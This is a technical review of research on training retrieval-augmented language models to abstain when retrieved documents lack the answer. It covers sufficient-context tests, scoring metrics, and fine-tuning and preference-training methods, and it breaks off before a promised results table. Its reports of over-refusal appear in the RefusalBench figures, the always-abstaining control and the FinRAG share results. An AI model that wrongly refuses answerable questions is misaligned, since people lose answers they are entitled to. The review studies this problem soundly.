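# Training retrieval-augmented models to abstain when evidence is missing

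## What a retrieval-augmented model should do when the documents lack the answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches documents, and a language model reads them along with the question before writing an answer. These documents are the model's context. Without them, the model can use only its memory, which is what it can recall from its weights, also called parametric knowledge. Memory becomes outdated and is patchy on obscure subjects, so developers add retrieval to supply facts that the model never learned or learned badly.

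A retrieval-augmented model may be given documents that are on the right subject but don't answer the question, either because the collection lacks the right document or because the search ranked it too low to pass on. Models often answer anyway. They can instead abstain by responding that the answer is unknown or that the documents don't support one. Researchers have tried several ways of training models to abstain, but they don't fully agree on when a model should do so.

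### One question, three contexts

One of the prompts in *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this example question: what year did the publisher of *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety*, a booklet for young people, close down? Answering it takes two steps, or "hops", which are finding the publisher and then finding out when it closed. In the context provided, one passage names the British Railways Board as the publisher of the 1991 booklet, and another says the board operated from 1963 to 2001, so the answer is 2001.

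Suppose the search had returned a passage about Dahl's novels and another about Quentin Blake's career as an illustrator. Both relate to the question, but neither helps answer it. Such documents are called distractors, and a model given only distractors should abstain.

A context that contains only half of what the question needs is an awkward case. Suppose the question asks when the board that published a booklet closed. The search finds the passage that names the board as publisher but misses the one that gives its closing date. The model may still recall from training that the board closed in 2001. If it answers "2001", the answer is correct, but nothing in the context supports it.

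Researchers disagree on whether answering from memory is a fault when the documents lack the answer. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering*, hold that a model may use memory to help interpret a passage but not as sufficient grounds for an answer, so it should abstain. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, accept memory as a source and count an abstention as correct only when neither the documents nor the model's own knowledge can answer the question. Below, an "unsupported answer" means any answer that the context does not support, whether true or false.

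*DeclineCraft* also has a good example of how distractors mislead. Its questions are about the video game *Minecraft*, and some concern items that were added to the game's wiki after the researchers froze their document collection. One such question is how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The search returns pages on leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, each with its own value. Gemma 4 31B replied that the context did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B said that copper horse armor was not a recognized item and would therefore provide 0 points, but the correct answer is 4. Thakur and colleagues call the second response a premise denial and do not count it as an abstention, because a missing page does not prove that the item does not exist.

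### Sufficient context

The railway example suggests a test for whether a model has enough information to answer, which Joren and colleagues define. A question Q with context C has sufficient context if and only if some answer A′ is a plausible answer to Q given the information in C. An answer is "plausible" here if it is of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace.

Sufficiency differs from the more familiar entailment test, which checks whether the documents imply a known answer. Suppose the answer key for the railway question wrongly listed 1997. The full context would fail the entailment test because it does not imply 1997, but it would still be sufficient because it gives a definite answer. Any context that entails the known answer is also sufficient. A context with a false closing date would be sufficient too, because the documents only have to settle the question,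 not be correct.

The test doesn't require knowing the answer in advance, so a system can apply it to live questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example in its prompt, matched the human label on 93% of 115 question-and-context pairs. Checking whether the known answer appears in the text matched the human label on 81%.

Some cases are borderline. A model may combine facts from the context but may not invent the link between them. For example, "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not establish where Bob was born. "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas, but adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille would settle it. Careful annotators could disagree about examples like the one about Ali, and any training set built on their labels will reflect some of that disagreement.

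### How often models answer anyway

Joren and colleagues ran five 2024 models on their 115 human-labelled pairs, 52 of which had insufficient context. On those 52, the models abstained 50% to 73% of the time, gave a wrong answer 15% to 40% of the time, and answered the rest correctly. GPT-4o gave the fewest wrong answers (8) and Gemini 1.5 Pro the most (21). These counts are too small to rank models with similar scores.

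They also found that adding documents made models abstain less. In one comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without documents and on 18.6% with them. But that comparison pools questions the documents answer with questions they don't, and retrieval is meant to reduce abstention on the first kind, so part of the drop is intended.

Thakur and colleagues separated 700 answerable questions from 300 unanswerable ones and tested newer models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Across 27 models in 40 configurations, retrieval raised the average rate of abstention on unanswerable questions from 17.1% to 56.4%, while the models attempted 97.3% of the answerable ones. Even with retrieval, then, the models failed to abstain on more than four in ten unanswerable questions. The abstention rate ranged from 13.0% for Qwen3-Next 80B to 87.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with its thinking mode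 off, and was not significantly associated with a model's size or release date.

Small models do no better. In *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026) told four models of 2 to 7 billion parameters to refuse when the documents did not support an answer, then replaced the evidence with distractors. The models gave the expected refusal 52% to 75% of the time, averaged over four datasets, though some of the misses may be formatting errors because the scoring required a set format. Li and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B answered 100% of questions whose support they had removed, and 33% once the prompt included an instruction to abstain. The 100% figure calls for some caution because, without that instruction, the model also scored under 3% on questions with full support, which suggests that exact-match scoring was a poor fit for its free-form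 replies.

Models can also refuse questions that the documents do answer. In *RefusalBench* (2025), GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but it wrongly refused more than 60% of the answerable questions. The best refusal accuracy of any model tested was 73.0% on single-document tasks and 47.4% on multi-document tasks. Any useful score has to count both missed refusals and wrong refusals.

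### Counting the outcomes

A question is either answerable or unanswerable, and the model either answers or abstains. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention research, sorts the results into five outcomes. The table shows these outcomes for a hypothetical test of 60 answerable and 40 unanswerable questions, before and after abstention training.

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstained |
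|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable, before | 45 | 15 | 0 |
| Answerable, after | 40 | 8 | 12 |
| Unanswerable, before | – | 30 | 10 |
| Unanswerable, after | – | 8 | 32 |

The dashes reflect the convention that any answer to an unanswerable question counts as wrong. When the model may fill gaps in the documents from memory, a question counts as unanswerable only if the model can't answer it from memory either.

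Nearly every measure in this literature is a ratio of these counts.

| Measure | Calculation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate | answerable questions attempted ÷ all answerable | 100% | 80% |
| Incorrect-refusal rate | abstentions on answerable questions ÷ all answerable | 0% | 20% |
| Supported accuracy | correct answers ÷ all answerable | 75% | 67% |
| Correct abstention rate | abstentions on unanswerable questions ÷ all unanswerable | 25% | 80% |
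| Unsupported-answer rate | answers to unanswerable questions ÷ all unanswerable | 75% | 20% |
| Coverage | all answers ÷ all questions | 90% | 56% |
| Precision | correct answers ÷ all answers | 50% | 71% |
| Correct minus wrong | correct answers − all wrong answers | 0 | 24 |
| Abstention precision | abstentions on unanswerable questions ÷ all abstentions | 100% | 73% |
| Abstention F1 | harmonic mean of abstention precision and correct abstention rate | 40% | 76% |

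Some papers call precision "reliable accuracy" or "selective accuracy". "Effective reliability" is the number of correct answers minus wrong answers, divided by the number of questions (0 and 0.24 in the example). If a system gives each answer a confidence score, researchers can vary the cut-off for answering and plot precision, or the error rate ("risk", which is one minus precision), against coverage. "Abstention recall" often means the correct abstention rate, but the formula in *Know Your Limits* adds wrong answers to answerable questions to the denominator, on the view that the model should have abstained there too. By that formula, the example goes from 18% to 67% instead of 25% to 80%.

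Whether training improved the model in the example depends on how much harm a wrong answer does relative to the value of a correct one, which will differ between a medical service and a trivia game. After training, the model gave five fewer correct answers and 29 fewer wrong ones. Scoring by correct minus wrong gives the two equal weight, and by that measure training helped a lot. If wrong answers do no harm, training made the model worse. Training is a net improvement if the harm of a wrong answer is more than 5/29, or about a sixth, of the value of a correct one.

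The incorrect-refusal rate can overstate over-refusal, which strictly means abstaining on a question the model could have answered correctly. The trained model abstained on 12 answerable questions, while its correct answers to such questions fell by five and its wrong answers by seven. If its other answers stayed the same, only five of the 12 abstentions were over-refusals.

Abstention F1 can be very misleading on its own. If half the test questions are unanswerable, a model that abstains on every question has an abstention precision of 50% and a correct abstention rate of 100%, and its abstention F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 66.7%. Li and colleagues trained such a model as a control by leaving out every training example that had an answer as its target. It scored 66.67% on abstention F1 without answering any question correctly.

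The same problem can hide the opposite habit, answering too often. Thakur and colleagues report a balanced F1 that treats an attempt as the positive prediction. They divide the attempt rate by the sum of the attempt rate and the unsupported-answer rate, then take the harmonic mean of that figure and the attempt rate. With this score, the example goes from 73% to 80%. A model that answers everything gets 66.7%, and Qwen3-Next 80B, which abstained on only 13% of the unanswerable questions, scored 69.4%. Reporting the attempt rate and the correct abstention rate side by side shows both habits, but not whether the attempted answers were right.

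### Three kinds of training

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of a given target response to each input by minimizing the target's negative log-probability, summed over its tokens. To teach abstention, researchers add training examples whose context lacks the answer and whose target is a fixed sentence such as "Insufficient information." Joren and colleagues tried a version of this on a small model, but the model still gave wrong answers far more often than it abstained.

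Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of responses to the same input, making the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. For the railway question with only distractors, the preferred response would be an abstention and the rejected one an invented year. With the full context, the correct year would be preferred and the abstention rejected. The pairs give the model an explicit signal against each mistake, which a single target response does not.

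In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a reward function scores each one, and high-scoring responses become more probable. Rajapakse and de Rijke, for instance, add a bonus to the reward when the response matches the correct answer, or a set refusal marker if the question is unanswerable, and subtract the same amount otherwise. The relative size of the rewards matters because a model can earn rewards for refusals by refusing too often. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that training was more stable when the reward covered answer quality first and refusal afterwards.

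### Where researchers differ

*Abstain-R1* (2026) argues that reliable abstention does not emerge automatically from scale or standard post-training, and that dedicated training improves it. Its model was trained without retrieved documents, so the result applies to RAG only indirectly. Researchers disagree about what the training should contain.

Li and colleagues attribute the problem to the training examples. A model trained only to give answers has no example of what to do when evidence is missing, so they show it the same question with and without its supporting documents. Researchers who favour preference pairs have to decide which response to prefer when the documents lack the answer but the model remembers it, which brings back the dispute over the half-complete context. Those who use reinforcement learning disagree about how much to reward the model for not answering. Another approach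 trains the model to judge its evidence explicitly, for example with special "reflection tokens" that record whether a passage supports a sentence. Some researchers prefer to leave the answering model unchanged and use a prompt or a separate filter to decide when to abstain, as Joren and colleagues do with a small model that predicts wrong answers.

Two disputes apply to all of these approaches. One is whether training improves a model's judgement of evidence or just makes it answer less. In the invented test, a model that discarded a fifth of its answers at random would also have had an attempt rate of 80%, but it would have answered 24 of the unanswerable questions instead of 8. Real results are not always so clear. The other dispute is whether abstention transfers to other kinds of missing evidence. A model that has learned to abstain when the documents cover only Dahl's novels and Blake's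 drawings may still supply a year when they name the publisher but give no closing date.

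## Training on questions with and without their supporting documents

Li and colleagues based their method, Regime Boundary Alignment (RBA), on the view that models answer without evidence because they never saw any other response in training. Their September 2026 results are the strongest evidence for this view. An earlier experiment by Joren and colleagues, which also added abstentions to the training set, largely failed.

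### What answer-only training leaves open

Two models might both answer "2001" when the railway question comes with its full context but behave differently when given only the passages on Dahl's novels and Blake's drawings, with one abstaining and the other inventing a year. If the training inputs don't include this distractor-only context, the fine-tuning loss has no term for it. Both models then have the same loss, so minimizing it can't favour the one that abstains.

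Li and colleagues prove a general version of this, assuming that a model's output on one input does not constrain its output on another. Under that assumption, a loss computed only on supported contexts leaves the output on unsupported contexts undetermined. Adding a term for abstaining on unsupported contexts, with any positive weight, determines that output.

The assumption doesn't hold for real neural networks, because the same weights produce every output. Training on supported contexts will change what a model does with unsupported ones, but the proof doesn't show whether the change makes abstention more or less likely. It shows only that answer-only training doesn't guarantee abstention. We need experiments to determine whether such training causes guessing.

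Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions with retrieved documents, always using the correct answer as the target. The prompt told the model to respond "I don't know" if it was uncertain. Before this training, the model abstained on 11.8% of test questions from MuSiQue and 9.2% from HotpotQA, two datasets of mostly multi-hop questions. Afterwards it abstained on none, although the instruction was still in the prompt. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of abstention across 20 datasets, reports a similar result outside RAG, where extra training for reasoning made models more accurate but less likely to abstain.

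Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, offer a mechanism. Some training examples ask for facts that the model doesn't know. It can't easily learn to produce the right answer to each of them, but it can still lower its loss by learning what responses to such questions usually look like. The best guess that ignores the question is

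P_unf = argmin_P Σ L(P, sᵢ),

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar examples and sᵢ is the target of each one. In supervised fine-tuning, this guess is simply the distribution of their targets. If all the targets are confident answers, the model learns to give a confident answer whenever it is lost.

In one experiment, Llama 2 7B was trained on trivia questions without documents. When every target was the correct answer, the model gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. When the targets for unfamiliar questions were "I don't know", it abstained more as familiarity fell. When the same number of "I don't know" targets were assigned at random, its abstentions were unrelated to familiarity. The model's behavior therefore depended on which questions had "I don't know" targets, even when the number of those targets was fixed. The same may hold for missing documents, since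 the model lacks the answer in both cases, but these experiments don't test that.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested whether the examples already in an ordinary fine-tuning set could instead be used to teach abstention. They estimated how strongly each example pushed a model towards or away from abstaining, then intervened on 2.5% of the set. Doubling the weight of the helpful examples, or deleting the harmful ones, had weak and inconsistent effects on four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. Replacing the responses of the same examples with abstentions reliably raised abstention, and by more than rewriting randomly chosen examples did. The larger effect of new responses fits the idea of a missing action. However, the main test used questions that nobody knows the answer to, and some of the gains faded with further training.

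### Training to answer through noise

Some RAG training includes contexts without the answer but still uses an answer as the target. *RAFT* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024) is a recipe for adapting a model to a fixed collection of documents, such as a company's records. For a fraction P of the training questions, the context holds the document with the answer plus some distractors. For the rest, it holds only distractors. The target in both cases is the correct answer, along with reasoning that leads to it.

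The distractor-only examples are meant to make the model memorize answers from the collection. Zhang and colleagues found that the best value of P ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the dataset. But every test context in this comparison included the document with the answer, so the comparison did not measure what the model does when that document is missing.

In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) instead aimed to keep irrelevant documents from making a model's answers worse. Their method, RetRobust, pairs each training question with the top search result, a low-ranked result or a passage retrieved for another question, with equal probability. The target is again always the correct answer. About 1,000 examples were enough to make Llama 2 13B robust. When given random passages, it did about as well as a model fine-tuned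 without retrieval.

Whether this is good training depends on the disputed question of whether a model's memory is a legitimate source. If it is, a model that knows the answer should ignore a useless passage and give the answer. To reduce the risk of training on questions the model can't answer, Yoran and colleagues dropped single-hop questions that a much larger model, code-davinci-002, got wrong. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee that the answer is in either the passage or the memory of the smaller model they trained. If Kang and colleagues are right about the mechanism, each example where the answer is in neither slightly encourages the model to guess. On Li and colleagues' stricter view, every distractor-only example in both recipes has the wrong target.

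### Earlier training sets with unanswerable questions

Before RAG became popular, *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) criticized the answer-only data in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset in which each question came with a paragraph guaranteed to contain the answer. A system could do well by picking the phrase that seemed most related to the question, without checking that the paragraph supported that answer.

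SQuAD 2.0 added 53,775 unanswerable questions to the original SQuAD dataset. Crowdworkers wrote each question to be relevant to a paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain something that looked like an answer. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whales without naming it, then mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The unanswerable question asks for the name of the treaty, and a system that only looks for the name of a law will wrongly answer with the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

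The best system of the time scored 66.3 on a measure that gives full marks for a correct abstention and partial marks for overlapping words. Humans scored 89.5, and abstaining on everything would have scored 48.9. Rajpurkar and colleagues also tried making unanswerable examples automatically, either by editing questions with rules or by pairing them with other paragraphs from the same article. Such examples are easier to recognize than handwritten ones. The best system trained and tested on them scored at least 15 points higher than the best system on the handwritten questions.

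*DisentQA* (Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues, 2022) trained models to abstain using examples that take very little work to make. It started from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with Wikipedia passages, replaced each passage with either nothing or a random passage, and set the target answer to "unanswerable". Some versions of the model also had to give a separate answer from memory.

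With an empty context, every version of the 11-billion-parameter T5 model abstained more than 99% of the time. With a random passage, the rate was only 28% or 36%, depending on whether the model gave one answer or two. That rate rose above 99% when the training data also included counterfactual passages, where a false answer replaced the true one and the model had to repeat the false one. The counterfactual examples plausibly taught the model to take its answer from the passage rather than from memory, which helped it detect when the passage had none.

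Two years later, Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva (2024), in *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering*, trained smaller T5 models on the same data and examined what they had learned. One of these models abstained on 98% of random passages without any counterfactual training. That conflicts with the earlier 28%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. More importantly, the model's abstention rate fell to 1.1% on short passages that ChatGPT had written to discuss the question without answering it. For a question about who plays King Joffrey in *Game of Thrones*, for example, the passage praised the performance but never named the actor.

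The model had probably learned to check whether a passage was on topic. That check filters out random passages but is nearly useless in RAG, where the search step selects on-topic passages.

Adding the unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0 to the training data raised abstention on these related passages to 99.9%. On a second type of passage, which mentioned the correct answer but not in connection with the question, the rate rose from 68.1% to 100%. These are large gains from an existing dataset, but Abdumalikov and colleagues report abstention only on unanswerable questions, so the new model may also abstain more on answerable ones. Their passages may also be easier than real search results. The King Joffrey passage contains no actor's name, whereas a search would tend to return pages that name many actors.

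### How Regime Boundary Alignment works

RBA applies the same lesson to retrieved documents, but it goes further in controlling what differs between answerable and unanswerable examples. SQuAD 2.0 pairs one paragraph with different questions. RBA keeps the question and the correct answer fixed and changes the documents, giving three contexts for every question. Applied to the railway question, they would be:

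| Context | Documents | Target response |
|---|---|---|
| C⁺ | the two passages on the British Railways Board | "2001" |
| C± | those two passages, plus distractors | "2001" |
| C⁰ | the distractors only | "Insufficient information." |

Without the middle context, C±, the model would see distractors only in examples where it should abstain, and could learn to abstain whenever a distractor was present. Since C± and C⁰ contain the same distractors, the model can only determine the right response from whether the supporting documents are present.

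For one question, the loss is

L = ℓ(g | C⁺) + α ℓ(g | C±) + γ ℓ(a₀ | C⁰),

where g is the correct answer, a₀ is the abstention sentence and ℓ is the negative log-probability of the whole response. Li and colleagues set α to 1 and γ to 0.5, so a mistake on the unsupported context costs half as much. Setting γ to 0 removes the abstention term and gives ordinary answer-only training on the two supported contexts. That version is their main baseline.

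A low enough loss also guarantees that the model gives the right choice between g and a₀ the higher probability. If the wrong choice is at least as probable as the right one, the right one has a probability of at most one half, so its negative log-probability is at least log 2. The total weight of the wrong choices therefore can't exceed L / log 2. With the weights above, the model must get all three choices right on any question whose total loss is under 0.34. This bound applies only to questions for which the loss has been computed, so it can't show that the behaviour carries over to new ones.

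Li and colleagues built the training set from questions in three multi-hop datasets (MuSiQue, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA) and in TriviaQA, whose questions mostly need a single fact. The annotations in these datasets mark which documents support the answer, so those documents are easy to remove. The set had 2,000 questions with distractors from BM25, a standard keyword search, and 147 harder ones from TriviaQA.

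The main model was Qwen3-8B, trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small set of adjustments to them. The LoRA rank, which controls how many adjustments there are, was 16. Training made six passes over the data with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. At test time the model received only the question and its documents, with no separate filter or confidence threshold.

### What RBA changed

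The test had 863 new questions, each asked once with its supporting documents and once with only distractors. The table gives averages over the four datasets, taking the median of three training runs.

| Training | Supported accuracy | Unsupported-answer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only (γ = 0) | 66.13% | 100% |
| RBA | 66.13% | 0% |
| RBA, with unrelated documents as C⁰ | 65.62% | 66.58% |
| RBA, without any answer targets | 0% | 0% |
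| RBA, without the 147 harder questions | 64.64% | 0% |

RBA eliminated unsupported answers on this test, and the two models had the same median accuracy. The identical medians are a coincidence, since RBA was 0.65 points better on MuSiQue and between 1.17 and 1.52 points worse on the other three datasets. When the two models are compared question by question and the results are averaged over the runs, RBA's accuracy is 0.58 points lower, with a 95% interval for the difference from −1.84 to 0.67. The data are therefore compatible with no loss of accuracy and with a loss of nearly two points. Results were similar for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, where unsupported answers fell from 100% to 0% and accuracy changed by 0.2 points or less.

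The figures here come from the paper's results table, which agrees with the main text but not with the abstract. The abstract reports a reduction of "more than sixty percentage points" on the three multi-hop datasets. It also reports that RBA improves supported accuracy on TriviaQA, where the table shows a fall from 55.47% to 54.30%. Perhaps the abstract describes an earlier round of experiments.

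Li and colleagues measured the 100% baseline by testing the answer-only model with its training prompt, which had no instruction to abstain. Adding one might have narrowed the gap, but a large effect seems unlikely because Joren and colleagues' answer-only model never abstained even when the prompt invited it to.

The control without answer targets is the always-abstaining model mentioned earlier, the mirror image of the answer-only baseline.

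In the control with unrelated documents, the model was trained on as many abstention examples as in full RBA, but the documents in them came from other questions. It still answered two thirds of the unsupported questions in the test, where the distractors were on topic. Abdumalikov and colleagues found much the same failure in an older model trained with random passages. The model answered 99.22% of the unsupported questions on TriviaQA, compared with 50% to 59% on the multi-hop datasets. Li and colleagues suggest that the model most often has an answer in memory for trivia questions. Their suggestion is more credible because instructing the untrained model to abstain also failed on TriviaQA.

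The control doesn't quite show that RBA works because the model sees the same question with and without support. Swapping in unrelated documents breaks the match between the contexts, but it also makes the unsupported contexts off-topic, and either change could explain the result. A better control would use on-topic distractors for a separate set of questions that never appear with their support. SQuAD 2.0 gives some reason to think this would work as well, because its unanswerable questions are not copies of answerable ones and they still fixed the problem for T5. On-topic unsupported examples seem important, but it is still unclear whether they need to be matched question by question.

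### An attempt that failed

Joren and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment looks similar in design. They took 2,000 questions with retrieved documents from each of MuSiQue and HotpotQA and made three versions of each training set. In the first, every target was the correct answer. In the second, they changed the targets of 400 random examples (20%) to "I don't know". In the third, they made the same change to 400 examples whose context an automatic rater had judged insufficient. They expected the second and third versions to make the model abstain more and give fewer wrong answers.

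| Mistral 7B with retrieved documents | MuSiQue: correct / abstained / wrong | HotpotQA: correct / abstained / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 28.8% / 11.8% / 59.4% | 46.6% / 9.2% / 44.2% |
| Answers only | 31.4% / 0% / 68.6% | 43.4% / 0% / 56.6% |
| 20% "I don't know", at random | 23.0% / 1.2% / 75.8% | 41.6% / 0.8% / 57.6% |
| 20% "I don't know", insufficient contexts | 23.0% / 2.2% / 74.8% | 41.2% / 2.0% / 56.8% |

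The abstention examples had only a tiny effect compared with answer-only training. The fine-tuned models still abstained far less than the model Joren and colleagues started with, and they gave more wrong answers and fewer correct ones. Choosing examples with insufficient contexts hardly helped either. On 500 test questions per dataset, it raised abstentions from 6 to 11 on MuSiQue and from 4 to 10 on HotpotQA.

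These percentages cover all test questions, including those with sufficient context. But more than half of the questions in each dataset had insufficient context, so even if all the abstentions were on those questions, the model abstained on only about 4% of them.

The simplest version of the missing-action view doesn't easily explain this result. The model rarely abstained even though it was trained on 400 examples of abstaining, all of which had insufficient contexts in the third version. Something else about the training must matter.

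### Why the results differ

Both teams trained the same release of Mistral 7B, and RBA reduced its rate of unsupported answers to 0%, so the choice of model can't be the reason. Nearly everything else differed, as this comparison of RBA with Joren and colleagues' third training set shows.

| | Li and colleagues | Joren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Same question with and without support | yes | no |
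| Abstention targets | one of every three contexts, at half weight | 20% of examples |
| Unsupported contexts with an answer as target | none | probably most of them |
| LoRA rank | 16 | 4 |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Passes over the data | 6 | 1 (MuSiQue) or 2 (HotpotQA) |
| Unsupported contexts in the test | all support removed | whatever the retrieved or supplied passages lacked |

A natural suspicion is that 20% was too small a share. The weights in RBA's loss speak against this. They are 1, 1 and 0.5, so the abstention term has a fifth of the total weight, the same as in Joren and colleagues' data. (The real balance also depends on how long the responses are, because the loss adds up over words.)

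Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues (2026) tested the share of unanswerable examples directly, although in another setting. In *FinRAG-12B*, they trained a 12-billion-parameter model to answer bank customers' questions and tried shares from 10% to 30%, in steps of two points. A share of 22% worked best, and above 26% the model refused too many answerable questions. Their 22% seems to be the ratio of unanswerable examples to other examples; by their numbers, unanswerable examples made up 18% of the whole set. With this training, abstention on their test rose from 4.3% of questions to 12.0%. The unanswerable examples were on topic but had no answerable twins. So about a fifth can be enough, at least for a larger model with 17,795 unanswerable examples.

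Contradictory targets are a better candidate explanation. Joren and colleagues changed the target to abstention for 400 examples with insufficient context, but not for all such examples. They report that only 44% of the HotpotQA questions they drew from had sufficient context. If their sample was typical, about 1,120 of the 2,000 training examples had insufficient context, and about 720 of those still had an answer as the target. The model therefore saw more examples of answering without sufficient context than of abstaining. In RBA, every unsupported context has abstention as its target. According to Kang and colleagues, a model that can't find the answer falls back on the typical targets of such examples. In Joren's data most of those would have been answers, so the model would tend to answer instead of abstaining. This is conjecture, because neither team varied how many of the unsupported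 examples kept their answers.

The strength of the training is another possible explanation, but nobody has isolated its effect. RBA used a learning rate ten times higher and made more passes. Assuming that its batch size of 8 counts questions, it made roughly 1,600 updates to the model, against 125 for Joren and colleagues' MuSiQue model and 250 for their HotpotQA model. Even with the contradictory targets, "I don't know" would have been by far the most common single response to insufficient contexts in Joren and colleagues' data, at more than a third. A model that had fitted those data well should arguably have abstained on more than 4% of such questions, so the training may have been too light. However, it was strong enough to eliminate the untuned model's abstentions. Light training could plausibly do this if it mainly taught the model to give short answers, which made up 80% of the targets.

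Joren and colleagues also report that training was not smooth and that different checkpoints (saved versions of the model) gave very different results. They kept the checkpoint with the highest percentage of correct answers. An abstention does not count as a correct answer, so this selection may have favoured a checkpoint that abstained less.

Finally, the tests were not equally hard. Li and colleagues removed every supporting document, as they had in training. Joren and colleagues used the passages that came with MuSiQue and those that a search returned for HotpotQA, so many of their insufficient contexts probably contained part of the needed evidence. RBA's model still answered most questions when Li and colleagues left in one of several supporting documents, so it would probably not score anywhere near 0% on Joren and colleagues' test. This difference in difficulty can explain some of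 the gap but hardly all of it, because the untuned Mistral model abstained several times as often on the same questions.

Controlled tests support only two of these explanations, the need for both kinds of target and the need for on-topic unsupported contexts. Three more runs on the same 2,000 questions could distinguish among the rest. One would relabel all the insufficient examples and keep the light training, another would keep the contradictory targets and train as heavily as RBA, and the third would combine the relabeling with the heavier training.

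## Preference training, and whether memory may stand in for missing documents

RBA and the other methods covered so far give the model one target response for each input. Preference training pairs that target with a response to avoid. Whoever builds the pairs has to decide whether each context calls for an answer or an abstention. Trust-Align makes abstention the preferred response whenever the documents don't support an answer, while Divide-Then-Align (DTA) does so only if the model can't recall the answer either.

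### The preference loss

Both systems use direct preference optimisation (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback. That older procedure trains a separate reward model on people's choices between responses, then trains the language model to earn a high reward. DPO trains the language model on the choices directly. For an input x with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, the loss is

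L = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] ),

where π is a response's probability under the model in training, π₀ is its probability under a frozen copy from before training, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The constant β controls how closely the model has to stay to the frozen copy.

In this example, the railway question comes with only distractors, the preferred response is an abstention, and the rejected response is "1997". The table uses invented probabilities and sets β to 0.5, the value in Trust-Align.

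| | Probability of abstention | Probability of "1997" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 30% | 0.69 |
| After training, as intended | 20% | 10% | 0.17 |
| After training, another possibility | 1% | 0.5% | 0.17 |

Before training, both ratios are 1, so the loss is −log σ(0), or log 2. If training works as intended, the abstention becomes ten times as probable as before and "1997" a third as probable. The logarithms of the ratios then differ by log 30, or 3.4, and multiplying by β = 0.5 gives 1.7. The gradient also includes a weight that shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair correctly, here from 0.50 to 0.15, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly.

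The last row has the same loss, although the abstention has become less probable. The loss depends only on how the two responses change relative to each other, and the probability they lose could all go to other invented years. DTA reports a version of this problem and adds a second loss term to deal with it.

### Trust-Align: abstain unless the documents support an answer

Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG*, compare RAG to a reading-comprehension test, where answers must come from the passage, not from what the reader already knew. Their models write answers with a citation after each statement, or a fixed apology if the documents don't help. A question counts as answerable if the documents support at least one claim in the reference answer, so the model should answer the part of a multi-part question that the documents cover.

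Song and colleagues label the contexts by searching for the text of a known claim, then checking any match with an entailment model. The second step catches accidental matches. For example, 38 is the answer to a question about how many state parks Virginia has. A retrieved passage mentions "38 miles" of the Appalachian Trail, which matches the number but doesn't answer the question.

They built the training pairs from about 10,000 questions in three datasets. ASQA has ambiguous questions that need several short answers, QAMPARI has questions whose answers are lists, and ELI5 has Reddit posts asking for explanations. For each question, they retrieved 100 passages and picked five that covered the known answer as well as all 100 did. They then recombined passages to make contexts that supported different parts of the answer. For unanswerable contexts, they chose passages that resembled the supporting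 ones but supported none of the claims. This produced about 70,000 contexts, and the same question could appear both with support and with on-topic distractors, much as in RBA.

For answerable contexts, GPT-4 wrote the preferred response by joining the supported claims, and a program added the citations. For unanswerable ones, the preferred response was the apology. For the rejected responses, Song and colleagues used actual model mistakes. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the source datasets, ran it on all the contexts and found 40,985 faulty responses, many with more than one error.

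| Error in the response | Number of responses | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Answered an unanswerable question | 13,067 | 0.50 |
| Refused an answerable question | 8,786 | 0.50 |
| Missed or misstated claims | 14,783 | 0.40 |
| Gave redundant citations | 12,656 | 0.34 |
| Gave citations that don't support the statement | 9,592 | 0.26 |

The researchers added up the weighted errors in each response, then kept the worst half of the responses to answerable questions and the worst half of those to unanswerable ones. This left about 19,000 pairs. By these counts, roughly a third of the pairs train the model to refuse, and the rest train it to answer, or to answer and cite better.

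### What Trust-Align changed

Song and colleagues evaluate models with a trust score, the average of three F1 scores:

Trust score = ⅓ (F1 for refusals + F1 for answer correctness + F1 for citations).

The refusal part is an average of two F1 scores, one for refusing unanswerable questions and one for attempting answerable ones. Answer correctness measures how many of the claims supported by the documents appear in the response. A correct answer from memory to an unanswerable question adds nothing to the correctness score and lowers the refusal score. The trust score therefore measures how well a model follows the documents-only rule, but not whether the rule is a good one.

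The next table shows results for Llama 3 8B on ASQA. FRONT is an earlier method that trains a model to find supporting quotes before it writes a cited answer.

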